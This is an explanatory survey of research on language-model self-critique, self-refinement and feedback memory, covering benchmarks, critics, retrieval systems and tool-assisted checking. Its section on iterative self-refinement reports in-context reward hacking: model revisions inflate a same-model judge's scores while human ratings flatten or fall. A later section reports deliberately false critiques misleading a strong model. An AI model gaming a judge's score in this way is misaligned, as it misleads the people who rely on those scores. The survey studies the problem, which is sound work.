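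The size of the accuracy losses without the answer key depends partly on the wording of the prompt. The prompt shown for GPT-3.5 included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. The mildest was an instruction to verify whether the answer was correct and explain. After two rounds with that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA. Each drop amounts to one question out of 200, so self-critique didn't help the stronger model, and it is doubtful that it did harm. With the same prompt, Llama-2 fell much further, from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K.

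Earlier tests had two other weaknesses besides the answer key. One was that the initial outputs often came from a poor prompt. In the concepts task from Self-Refine, the generation prompt didn't clearly require the text to include every concept, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. Under those conditions, ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, and a newer version of the model covered 81.8% on its first attempt. Applying the Self-Refine feedback to these outputs lowered coverage to 75.1%.

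The other weakness was that the methods being compared made unequal numbers of attempts. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers before answering again. On GSM8K, three copies debating for one round produced six answers and reached 83.2% accuracy. *Self-consistency*, which takes independent answers and chooses the most common one, reached 85.3% with six answers. With nine answers each, debate reached 83.0% and self-consistency 88.2%.

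### Conditions for a fair test

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned objections like these into conditions and applied them to the literature up to May 2024. To show that a model can correct itself, an experiment has to start from the best first output the model could have produced with the available resources. If the reviser has a clear instruction or a search engine, the first attempt should have it too wherever possible. The correction loop can't use the correct answers. A claim that self-correction beats other methods also requires comparison with a strong alternative, such as a majority vote, that uses about the same amount of compute.

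Many well-known positive results fail one of these conditions. In some experiments on removing harmful content, the first prompt did not ask the model to avoid it. In Self-Refine, some examples in the generation prompts had wrong labels, while the feedback prompts were sound. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown successful self-correction from prompted feedback on general tasks under fair conditions. They also argued that studies reporting failure should use strong feedback prompts. Much of the research, including that of Huang and colleagues, used simple ones.

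The survey found that correction had worked in three other situations: where verification is exceptionally easy, where reliable outside feedback is available, and where developers have fine-tuned models on large amounts of feedback data.

### The argument for self-critique, premise by premise

The case for asking a model to correct itself rests on the premises that checking an output is easier than producing it, that the model can check its own work, and that it can correct the errors it finds.

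Some answers are easier to check than to produce. In the Game of 24, a player has to combine four numbers to make 24, and a line of arithmetic can confirm a combination that took a search to find. A list of politicians born in New York is also easier to check, because the model can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues count answers that can be split into separately checkable parts among the few cases where prompted self-critique works.

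A word problem may offer no such shortcut. In one from GSM8K, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first removed the four absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18 instead of $24. To notice the error, a reader has to see that the 0.75 already accounts for the absences, which is most of the difficulty of the original problem.

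GPT-3.5 reached $24 after reviewing its answer, and Huang and colleagues present this as a successful correction. But the critique is wrong, because it treats as a mistake the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is given in the question. The better answer is therefore poor evidence that the critique helped, and a second attempt without a critique might have done as well.

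The second premise, that a model can check its own work, had little support in these experiments. In Self-Refine's mathematics task, ChatGPT approved almost everything. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time on GSM8K, and when it did change an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. They conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

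False alarms do more harm as the task model improves. GPT-4 began at 95.5% on GSM8K, so it had about 21 right answers for every wrong one. If its critiques had fixed a third of the errors, accuracy would have risen by 1.5 points, but changing one in 64 of the right answers to a wrong one would have cancelled that gain.

Capable models are better at acting on a critique than at producing a good one. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which Self-Refine failed to improve a program or a mathematical solution. The feedback recommended an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and misplaced the error in 33%, while the model mishandled good feedback in only 6%. Weaker models had more trouble using feedback. Vicuna-13B often repeated its old output or generated an invented conversation, even when the feedback was correct.

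A model may be unable to correct an answer even when it is told that the answer is wrong. When GPT-4 answered HotpotQA questions from memory and was told, based on the answer key, which answers to reconsider, it corrected 10 of its 51 errors. A model's own critique can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

### Rising scores and flat quality

These failures don't rule out self-critique for style or safety, and Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. But open writing usually has no answer key that would reveal a bad critic, and the critic's own score may decide which draft is kept.

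Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a model's essay scores with human ratings. They began with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, a model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on a rubric and wrote suggestions, and the same model acting as author then revised it. Three human raters, who all had a humanities degree or worked as humanities teachers, scored each draft on the same rubric without seeing the earlier versions.

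With GPT-3.5 as both judge and reviser, the judge and human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell. Pan and colleagues call this *in-context reward hacking*. Without any training, the revisions come to raise the judge's scores without satisfying the people whose preferences those scores are meant to represent. Human and model scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or declined later. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and human ratings of its later drafts rose.

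Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the author share the same weaknesses because they are the same model, but that can't be the whole explanation. They also had GPT-3.5 score each draft without the conversation that had produced it, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. When the judge and the author saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. The shared history seems to matter at least as much as the shared model. If so, a simple precaution is to have a fresh copy of the model score each draft without the history. In Self-Refine, by contrast, the reviser sees every earlier output and critique.

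### Self-critique in reasoning models

All the models in these experiments predate *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A reasoning model may recheck several steps, so its first answer often already includes some self-critique. This rechecking should make it a better critic, but it also leaves fewer easy errors for a later critique to catch. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was the only model in *RealCritic* to improve on its own answers, although part of that gain may have come from completing unreadable answers.

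When QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, judged its own flawed reasoning in *RiddleBench* (2025), it detected the flaw in 17.3% of trials and missed it in 67.7%. It detected flaws in another model's reasoning 44.1% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to a bias towards confirming one's own conclusions. Another possible explanation is that QwQ's own errors cluster on riddles it doesn't understand, while the other model also failed on riddles that QwQ finds easy. The test used only flawed reasoning, so it doesn't measure false alarms. QwQ 32B is also small by 2026 standards, so the strongest current systems may do much better.

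*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) is better designed to separate these explanations. It inserts a wrong answer or reasoning step into the model's own output, and scores corrections of these errors separately from corrections of errors in a user's message. Because the experimenter supplies the error, the test doesn't depend on the model failing a question that is hard for it.

The prompts have changed too. *Double-Checker* (2025) asks reasoning models to check every step of a solution, end with a verdict of right or wrong, and revise only if the verdict is wrong. This gives the model an explicit way to leave a good answer alone, which GPT-3.5 lacked when it was told to find problems. The paper also fine-tunes models to critique themselves. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) runs Self-Refine as a baseline for up to ten rounds. It uses generic feedback prompts,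 as Huang and colleagues had advocated, because hints about the task can inflate the results.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses the term "self-correction" for two different procedures. For word games, the model answers and then revisits its answer without writing a critique in between. For harder benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the paper adds a separate critique step. The first procedure is direct refinement, so an improvement under it would not be evidence that critiques help. The newer work has made the tests stricter, but it has less clearly shown that reasoning models reliably find their own mistakes.

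### Using a different critic

Another option is to have a different model write the critique. A critic with different training should miss different errors, and a stronger one should miss fewer. The *RiddleBench* results fit this, since QwQ caught another model's errors more than twice as often as its own. However, it still missed 45.2% of the other model's errors.

Madaan and colleagues tried a stronger critic on mathematics. Vicuna-13B alone solved 24.18% of the GSM8K problems, and accuracy rose to 40.5% when ChatGPT wrote the feedback and the revisions. ChatGPT solved 74.8% on its own, so it would have done far better to ignore Vicuna's answers. For this reason, Kamoi and colleagues want systems with a second model compared against other uses of the same resources, such as having the stronger model answer the question itself.

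*ToolRM* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, because the model that does the task also makes the revisions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes a function call (a structured request that a program can execute), a critic comments on it, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct edits it. With the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking trained as the critic, accuracy was 11.4 points higher than with no critic, but only 2.0 points higher than with the same model prompted for a critique. Prompting alone therefore raised accuracy by about 9.4 points.

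The critic and the task model belong to the same family and are the same size, so a useful critic needn't be larger than the model it helps. The critic probably helps because it reasons for longer, averaging 3,211 tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per output. But a critic that reasons for that long may work out the correct call itself and include it in the critique. One could test this by having Qwen3-4B-Thinking write the calls directly and checking whether it does as well as the task model does with critiques.

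## Critiques retrieved from stored feedback

A critic that reasons through thousands of tokens for every output uses a lot of compute. Much of that reasoning is repeated if users keep making similar requests and the model keeps making the same mistake. With stored feedback, someone explains the mistake once, and the system retrieves the explanation when a similar request comes in.

### How MemPrompt stores and reuses a clarification

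*MemPrompt*, by Madaan and colleagues, addresses mistakes that occur when a model misunderstands a question. In the main example, a user asks GPT-3 for a word similar to "good", and it replies, "The homophone of good is: wood", giving a word that sounds similar. The user wanted a synonym, and explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". The system saves the question with this clarification. When the user later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the earlier question and attaches its clarification to the new one. GPT-3 then replies, "The synonym of surprised is: amazed."

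Each reply has two parts, a statement of how GPT-3 understood the question ("the homophone of good is") and the answer ("wood"). GPT-3 writes in this form because all the worked examples in its prompt do. Madaan and colleagues wanted the first part because users who need to ask a question may be unable to judge the answer. Someone who asks for a synonym without knowing one can still see the word "homophone" and object to it. The feedback is therefore a critique of how the model understood the task. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 rarely paired a wrong understanding with a right answer, or the reverse.

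Some of the worked examples also contain a clarification. In one, the question is what sounds like "sighted", the clarification is that the user wants a homophone, and the answer is "the homophone for sighted is cited". The answer repeats the key word of the clarification, and GPT-3 learns from this pattern to follow clarifications.

The system searches its table of misunderstood questions and clarifications by using a small language model to turn each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares two questions by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The gate that keeps out irrelevant feedback is a threshold on this score, set at 0.9 for the word questions. If no stored question scores that high, GPT-3 gets the new question on its own. If one does, GPT-3 also gets the stored clarification and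 has to determine which parts of it matter.

GPT-3 receives the clarification before it answers the new question, so it has no draft to correct, and this is not strictly a revision. The memory prevents errors, and the only way to tell whether a clarification helped is to run the same questions with and without it.

### Four tasks and a simulated user

Madaan and colleagues retrieved stored feedback for four tasks. In the first, GPT-3 gives a synonym, antonym, homophone, definition or example sentence for a word, in response to questions with varied wordings such as "what is akin to fast?". In the second, it unscrambles a word. In the other two, it judges the ethics of a situation and says what the question is about. The feedback is one of ten categories, such as loyalty or harm, in one of these two tasks and a free-text rule of thumb in the other.

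A program simulated the users. It compared GPT-3's answer with the correct one and, if the answer was wrong, supplied the correct description of the task with a fixed probability, for example 0.5, because real users don't always complain. A lower probability filled the memory more slowly, but accuracy eventually caught up.

| Task | No memory (%) | Recent feedback in the prompt (%) | MemPrompt (%) |
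|---|---|---|---|
| Word relations | 37 | 80 | 98 |
| Unscrambling words | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| Ethics, category feedback | 48.3 | not tested | 60.0 |
| Ethics, free-text feedback | 34.4 | not tested | 45.2 |

The middle column shows a control method that fills the prompt with the most recent feedback, relevant or not, until there is no room left. On unscrambling, this did as well as looking up the right entry but cost about three times as much. On word relations, the lookup was clearly better.

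The word-task figures measure how often GPT-3 interpreted the question correctly, which in these tasks nearly always determined whether the answer was right. They are high partly because the task has only five relations, so a modest number of clarifications covers most of what the user can ask, and accuracy rose substantially within 300 questions. A better first prompt that explained the unusual wordings might have achieved much of the gain without a memory, and Kamoi and colleagues ask for this sort of comparison. A memory makes more sense when nobody can write the explanation in advance. Madaan and colleagues tested one such case, a simulated user who mixes Hindi and Punjabi words into English. GPT-3 misinterpreted the first requests but succeeded on later ones that reused words the user had explained.

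The simulated user in *MemPrompt* is also always right, unlike real users. *MemoryBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that learn from feedback, uses a language model to simulate the user. The model writes a critique of each response, predicts a satisfaction score and may "like" or "dislike" the response. Human annotators had difficulty telling its feedback from that of real people.

Lookup was harder on the ethics tasks because situations with the same moral can share almost no words. For example, "Tom hated skating because he had no sense of balance" and "Jordyn was trying to improve her soccer skills" both need feedback about practising to get better. Searching by the wording of the situation reached only 38.5% accuracy on the free-text version. Madaan and colleagues therefore trained a model to read a situation and write a rough guess at the feedback, then searched the memory for the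 entry closest to that guess. This raised accuracy to the 45.2% in the table. With this addition, the retrieval system includes a model trained to write feedback, which is close to a learned critic, although it reads only the situation and never the answer.

Retrieval still caused about a third of the remaining errors in a sample of ethics cases that GPT-3 misunderstood. Irrelevant feedback from the memory accounted for 18% of the errors. Another 50% came from a focus on an unimportant detail, and the retrieved feedback was at fault in 30% of those. In one case, someone looks up an ex-girlfriend on Instagram and is pleased that she is less pretty than before. The memory returned feedback about looking at people's social media, although the question was about judging people by their looks, and GPT-3 called the behavior good.

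### Turning old feedback into a new edit

*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar memory, but to revise an existing output. Its base model, proScript, writes plans for everyday goals, including which steps must come before others. For the goal "see an alligator", it allowed driving to the zoo and getting in the car in either order. The user's feedback was "Get in a car before driving". A second model, the *corrector*, reads the faulty plan and the feedback and writes an edit, in this case a change to the order of the two steps. An ordinary program then applies the edit.

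Because the feedback is general, the corrector has to identify where it applies in a given plan. It learns to do this through fine-tuning on 843 of 1,542 examples supplied by crowd workers, each containing a plan, a comment and the correct edit. Unlike a learned critic, which is trained to write critiques, the corrector is trained to use them.

When the corrector had the right feedback for each plan, 38% of its edits matched the reference edit exactly. A model of the same type, trained to correct plans without any feedback, matched 3.5%. This good control suggests that almost all of the success came from the feedback. Exact matching is harsh, because it counts "insert a step before step 4" as different from "insert it after step 3". Tandon and colleagues checked 50 edits that had failed to match and judged about 32% of them correct. They added 32 points to the 38% and estimated the real accuracy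 at about 70%. But all 50 edits came from the failures, so they should have added 32% of the remaining 62%, which gives about 58%.

Some comments were too abstract for the corrector. One plan for getting to a locker room contained the same walk twice, and the comment was "you can't go where you already are". The corrector swapped the order of the two walks instead of deleting one.

To test the memory, Tandon and colleagues took 72 plans from the test set and made a variant of each, sometimes by swapping in a synonym ("carton" for "box") but more often by analogy, such as turning a plan for lifting blinds into one for opening an oven door. They made sure that the original edit still applied to each variant. Without feedback, a model got 6.94% of the edits exactly right (5 of 72). It got 16.72% right (about 12) with feedback from the memory, and 22.2% (16) with the correct feedback supplied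 directly. The original plans and the variants arrived in random order, so a variant sometimes came up before anybody had commented on its original. This probably explains part of the gap between 12 and 16.

### Do similar inputs share feedback?

Both systems depend on an assumption, which the two papers word differently. With e for an error, x for an input, fb for feedback and ~ for "is similar to", Tandon and colleagues assume that

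e₁ ~ e₂ ⇔ fb₁ ~ fb₂

and *MemPrompt* assumes that

x₁ ~ x₂ ⇔ fb₁ ~ fb₂

The version about errors is close to a truism. If two plans omit the step of opening a door, the same comment applies to both. But a lookup can't compare errors, because nobody has yet identified the error in the new case (if somebody had, the memory would be unnecessary). Tandon and colleagues compare plans and Madaan and colleagues compare questions, so both methods also rely on the assumption that a given model makes similar errors on similar inputs.

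Stored feedback can help when a model repeats a misunderstanding on similar questions. If GPT-3 takes "what is akin to fast?" as a request for an antonym, it will probably do the same with "what is akin to pretty?". The phrase "akin to" causes the error and also makes the two questions similar enough for the search to match them. The search can then retrieve the clarification stored for the first question ("I wanted a synonym"), which also applies to the second.

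Retrieval works less well for factual errors in summaries, because the error depends on a single detail of the passage, and two passages can differ in that detail and still score as near-identical. One summary in *RL4F* turned Bill, the friend who betrays Michael, into Michael's father. Suppose the next passage is also about a man whose friend betrays him, and its summary gets the friendship right but places the betrayal after the man's wedding instead of before it. Because the two passages are very similar, the search returns the comment that Bill isn't Michael's father, but the new passage has no Bill. A more general comment, such as "check how the characters are related", would make sense for the new passage, but it would send the task model to a detail that is already right and leave the timing of the betrayal uncorrected.

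Tandon and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch on plans. They gave the corrector a comment written for a similarly worded plan in the training data, chosen so that the comment didn't apply to the test plan. Exact matches fell from 38% to 3%, compared with 3.5% for the model without feedback. This small difference shows only that the misleading feedback didn't help, though they conclude that it is worse than no feedback.

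Whether retrieval pays off depends on how often the retrieved feedback fits. If a share q of it fits and raises accuracy by g points, while the rest lowers accuracy by h points, the expected change is

q × g − (1 − q) × h

which is positive when q is greater than h/(g + h). In the experiments on plans, g is 34.5 and h is 0.5, so retrieval would pay if even 2% of the feedback fitted. But the model without feedback was almost always wrong, so there was little to lose. A task model that is usually right needs a much more reliable memory.

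These tests don't measure q, because the test with 72 variants guaranteed a suitable comment and the test with misleading comments included none that applied. How often real requests share errors must depend on the task.

### Feedback files that the model keeps itself

Recent systems often let the task model manage the memory. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) describes a memory that is a folder of text files. The model writes a text, receives feedback on it, and turns the feedback into general advice, which it saves in a new file or adds to an old one. Before it starts writing for the next task, it lists the file names and reads the files that look relevant. The lookup doesn't use vectors, so it depends on the model choosing sensible file names and recognizing them later.

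Gallego tested this on a new dataset, Rubric Feedback Bench, with 42 scenarios in five categories, mostly open-ended writing. The tasks in a category share a *rubric*, a marking scheme with three to seven weighted criteria. A separate Claude model, the judge, reads the rubric, scores each text and writes the feedback. Some rubrics are strange on purpose, such as one that gives 15% of the marks for "lexical anarchy" and treats perfect grammar as a failure.

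In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each did three tasks per category. With memory, they started at the same level as the plain model and, after two rounds of feedback, matched or exceeded a version that critiqued and rewrote every text. Memory cost much less to run, because after the feedback the model only reads some advice and writes one text. In a longer run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 12 tasks from different categories in random order. On the last task of each category, it scored 0.78 out of 1 with memory and feedback, and 0.52 without.

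The samples are very small. There are 15 texts per model, from three tasks in each of five categories. The claim about two rounds of feedback is based on the third task in each category, or five texts per model. The scores in the longer run also come from only a few texts.

The judge writes the feedback using the same rubric it scores with, which affects what the result means. One of the saved files reproduces parts of the rubric, including "LEXICAL ANARCHY (15% weight)". A model would not put broken grammar and color codes in a film review unless told to, so the plain model was bound to score badly, and in one series the score rose from 0 to 9.2 out of 10 after the first feedback. The memory does seem to be an effective way to pass on what a reader wants. But the self-critique version had the rubric too, and no version was given the rubric before writing its first draft. That comparison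 would show whether feedback and memory add anything to having the rubric.

All the tasks in a category share a rubric, so the assumption that similar inputs need similar advice holds within each category. It is less safe across categories, because the dataset includes moral dilemmas for which one rubric rewards weighing the consequences and another rewards strict duty. Two nearly identical requests can therefore need opposite advice.

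### Stored critiques from a critic that knows the answer

*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with a control that isolates the effect of the critiques. The task model first responds to questions whose correct answers are known. A critic, which is the same model with another prompt, then receives each question, the task model's answer and the correct answer, and writes a critique to store for later.

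Each critique must begin by restating the correct answer. Hassell and colleagues added this rule because the critics sometimes kept their own wrong answer even when given the correct one. The critique then gives the reasons the answer is right in this case and a more general lesson for similar questions.

The memory has two parts. *Episodic memory* holds the individual critiques, and for each new question the system retrieves the five most similar old questions with their critiques. *Semantic memory* is a single list of advice that the model compiles from all the critiques, and the system adds it to the prompt for every question. The control also retrieves similar old questions, with the correct answers but without critiques, so it draws on the same known answers.

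Six models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, took the test on seven datasets, which makes 42 combinations. These are the average gains in percentage points:

| What the memory contains | Gain over no memory | Gain over old questions with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual critiques | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Summary of advice | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Both | 8.1 | 4.6 |

Adding critiques to the bare answers therefore helped, and models with both kinds of memory beat the control in 32 of the 42 combinations. The summary alone was no better than a few solved examples.

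The critiques improved the models' understanding less than the 4.6 points suggest. The biggest improvement over the control, 8.9 points on average, went to gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model. About 40% of that came from one dataset, which asks the model to order five items under several conditions. On this dataset, the control, which puts old questions and answers in the prompt, made gpt-oss-20b run out of tokens on 60% of the items and lowered its accuracy from 58.0% to 34.0%. With both memories it scored 58.8%, so the critiques mainly reversed the drop caused by the control. GPT-5 almost never ran out of tokens, and it gained only 1.2 points over the control. It may work out the lesson from solved examples by itself. The critiques did reduce how much the three reasoning models reasoned, cutting their output by about 32% on average compared with the control.

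The differences between datasets fit the similar-inputs assumption well. Four of the datasets ask which of two books, films, games or anime series a user is more likely to have in their history. One user's choices have a lot in common, and for video games the six models averaged 55.7% accuracy without memory and 66.5% with both kinds. PubMed consists of technical medical questions that each depend on a different fact. A stored critique about stomach medication won't help with a question about another drug, even if the two questions look alike. Average accuracy on PubMed was 67.5% without memory and 67.3% with it.

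Hassell and colleagues also tested storing only the specific reasons or only the general lessons, for three models. The general lessons gave the best result in only one of 21 combinations, which is some evidence against the idea that feedback has to be general to be reusable. This is probably because the model sees the old question next to the critique and can draw the analogy itself. The corrector in *Learning to Repair* couldn't do this because it received only the comment.

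A false critique can sharply lower a capable model's accuracy. Hassell and colleagues had the critic argue for a wrong answer to the question the task model was about to answer. On the ordering problems, GPT-5 scored 81.6% alone, 100% with a truthful critique and 26.0% with a false one. In the formula above, g is 18.4 and h is 55.6, so critiques would have to be right at least 75% of the time to help on average. This is a worst case, since an irrelevant old critique usually misleads less than a deliberately false one about the current question. Still, it shows why a store that was harmless for a weak corrector could harm GPT-5.

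### Tests of memory in 2026

Two newer experiments use agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with the help of tools. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank, four times each. After each attempt, the agent wrote a rule for next time. In one condition, it learned only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. All agents, including those without memory, could search the bank's policy documents.

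For the open model Mistral Large, success or failure alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of the agent without memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% to 39.7%. The agents met the same tasks again, however, so these figures say little about reuse on merely similar ones. From that angle, the gain looks modest. Mistral Large without memory never solved 84 of the tasks. With corrections, it solved 22 of them at least once, although it had been given the right actions after each failure. Storing the correction was apparently the easier part, and finding and following it later was harder. (The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system in the test.)

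Tablan and colleagues also had each model read the memory that the other had built. Both did better than without memory, by 22.4 percentage points for Mistral Large and 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 5. *MemPrompt* assumes a fixed model with its own recurring errors, but rules about what the bank requires evidently help a different model too. Feedback on one model's peculiar misreadings might not help another model.

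In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) try to deal with misleading matches directly. Their system stores tested corrections, which are closer to edits than to critiques. Suppose a user asks for people aged at least 18, and the agent writes a database query with "age > 18", which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The system tries up to four small changes to the failed query and keeps one that gives a better result, here "age >= 18". It also records when the correction applies, here to requests that include the boundary value. This condition is meant to stop the system from applying the correction to a later request for people strictly above 18, which looks almost the same but needs the original "age > 18".

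On a new task, the agent first writes a draft. The system discards records whose conditions don't fit and passes up to three of the rest to a *selector*, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to choose one record or none. The selector also receives the draft, so it can choose none if the draft already includes the boundary value. *MemPrompt* can't do this because it has no draft to inspect.

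The memory raised the scores of the open model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 12.6 points across 12 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming and database queries. Pu and colleagues also compared the memory with ExpeL, an older method that stores written lessons from past attempts without testing them. The average score over two models, two types of agent and four of the areas was about 45 with no added memory, 47 with ExpeL's lessons and 60 with tested corrections.

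Individual scores vary widely. With ExpeL's lessons, one type of agent scored 17.2 on database queries and another scored 68.1. Giving an agent extra attempts at programming problems lowered its score from 48.7 to 38.1, which is hard to explain except as noise or a weak way of choosing among them. The tests also depend on reliable checkers. The checker for database queries compares the result with a reference answer, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Pu and colleagues found that even verified corrections could reverse the gains when used in unsuitable cases.

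## Critics that consult evidence or run tools

An evidence-based critic checks the current output against an outside source, such as a web page or the result of running a program. The source can supply a fact that the model got wrong and may be unable to correct from memory. Checking the current output also avoids relying on a stored correction, which can suit an old case but mislead on a new one.

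*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a *witness*, which is material that lets someone else check the claim, such as a counterexample or a failing test. For the soap plan, the claim might be that the dispenser is shut, and the witness might be a page of the dishwasher's manual. The task model might do just as well with the manual page alone, so an improved plan wouldn't show that the written claim helped.

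### How CRITIC checks an answer

In *CRITIC*, Gou and colleagues have the model answer first and search afterwards. One of the questions is which screenwriter with credits for *Evolution* co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Tea Leoni.

1. The model reasons from memory that the film is *The Family Man* and answers "David Diamond".
2. The prompt asks what is wrong with this answer. Following worked examples, the model first checks that the answer is plausible (the question wants a name, and this is one). It then writes one search query about the question and another about the answer.
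3. For each query, a program returns up to 400 characters from the top web page, and the model comments on what they imply.
4. The model concludes that the answer needs major revision and changes it to "David Weissman", which matches the answer key.

The loop runs for up to three rounds and stops early if the answer stays the same twice in a row.

Gou and colleagues present this example as a success, but the critique is wrong. According to the extracts, Diamond and Weissman co-wrote both films, so the first answer was also right. The answer key listed only Weissman, so the scoring counted a switch between two right answers as a correction.

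For mathematical problems, the model writes a short program, and the critique draws on the program's result or error message. To make text less offensive, Gou and colleagues use Perspective, a Google service that scores toxicity. A program, not the model, writes this critique by putting the worst score into a sentence, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult", and the model then rewrites the text.

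### What the tools contributed

Gou and colleagues collected their ChatGPT results in early 2023, so the scores are outdated, but their experiment included a control that many later ones lack. They removed the tool and kept the rest of the procedure, so the model had to supply its own evidence or toxicity scores.

| Task | Measure | First output | Critique without tool | Critique with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
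| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | F1 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | F1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | F1 | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | Solved (%) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | Solved (%) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP (problems about tables) | Solved (%) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Continuing a text | Probability of toxicity | 0.192 | 0.223 | 0.040 |

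F1 here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, not how well the critic tells correct answers from incorrect ones. On the factual questions, F1 rose by an average of 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without, so search accounts for most of the gain.

In mathematics, the average gain was 7.0 points with the interpreter and 5.5 without, so running the program added little. An interpreter detects crashes, and its output may reveal an absurd result, such as a negative number of pizzas. But Gou and colleagues sorted the 363 programs that were initially wrong on GSM8K and found that 77% had reasoning errors, such as an omitted condition. Those programs run normally and return a believable number. The loop repaired 57% of the programs with absurd results and 27% of those with reasoning errors. It fixed 117 programs in total and broke 41 that had been right, for a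 correction share of 8.9% and a regression share of 3.1%.

The large drop in toxicity scores may overstate how much the critiques helped, because Perspective both guided the revisions and scored the final texts. The loop also stopped as soon as a text scored below 10%, so repeated attempts would lower the final score somewhat even if the model ignored the critiques.

Search also made ChatGPT better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When it judged its own HotpotQA answers, its verdict was right 54.0% of the time without search and 76.5% with it. Confidence can also be measured without search, by having ChatGPT answer the same question 20 times and taking the share of answers that agree with its main answer. On HotpotQA, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as the search-based critique did, but search was better on the other two datasets.

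### RARR and the cost of changing the text

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) apply search to whole passages in *RARR*. They want each sentence to have a source, with as little change to the text as possible. One worked example in their prompts is a passage saying that airflow switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep.

The system first turns the passage into questions, including how often the nostrils switch. For each question it searches Google, splits five pages into extracts of four sentences and keeps the most relevant extract. One extract gives an average of about two hours. An *agreement model* then works out what the passage and the extract each imply about the question and decides whether they conflict. If they do, an *edit model* identifies the words to change and rewrites the passage, here replacing "45 minutes" with "2 hours". The model PaLM does everything except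 the search and the ranking of extracts. The critique is little more than a statement that the extract contradicts the 45 minutes.

Searching with a question can turn up evidence against a claim that searching with the original sentence misses. In one example, a search for the claim that California produces the most peaches found an article repeating it, while a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that ranked South Carolina first.

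Gao and colleagues measure the revision in two ways. With y for the original passage, y′ for the revision and A for the evidence, *attribution* is the share of sentences in y′ that A fully supports, according to human annotators. *Preservation* is

intent(y, y′) × max(1 − d(y, y′) / length(y), 0)

where intent is 1 if the revision completely keeps the purpose of the original and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or substituted. The nose passage has 170 characters and the edit changes 7, so preservation is 1 − 7/170, or 0.96. If the extract supports the new sentence, attribution rises by a quarter, because the passage has four sentences.

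Attribution and preservation are each easy to maximize alone. An editor can get perfect attribution by replacing the passage with a copy of a retrieved document, or perfect preservation by changing nothing. Deleting a doubtful sentence usually raises attribution but lowers preservation. Gao and colleagues therefore report both measures and their harmonic mean.

On factual passages written by PaLM, RARR raised attribution from 35.4% to 43.4% and scored 83.1 out of 100 for preservation. EFEC, an older editor fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages, raised attribution to 48.3% using the same search results, but scored only 10.4 for preservation. It often cut a passage down to one sentence. For example, it kept only the year of creation from a passage about an Indian pay commission, while RARR corrected the year of the commission's report and left the rest unchanged.

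The conflict between supporting every sentence and preserving the original passage is less severe than these systems' results suggest. Gao and colleagues edited 30 passages by hand until they judged every sentence to be supported, and preservation was still 88%. RARR left more than half of the sentences without full support, so finding the right evidence was probably a bigger obstacle than this conflict.

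A passage can also be fully attributed to a source and still be false. A passage naming California and one naming South Carolina could each get full marks for attribution if each were checked against an article that agreed with it.

### Separating the evidence from the critique

A critic can instead be limited to what the writer has already seen. Ateia and Kruschwitz (2025), in *Can Language Models Critique Themselves?*, tested roughly this setup at BioASQ, an annual competition in which systems search biomedical literature and answer experts' questions. A model drafted an answer from a set of extracts, wrote feedback on the draft by checking it against the same extracts, and then revised it. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and two reasoning models, o3-mini and, in later rounds, o4-mini.

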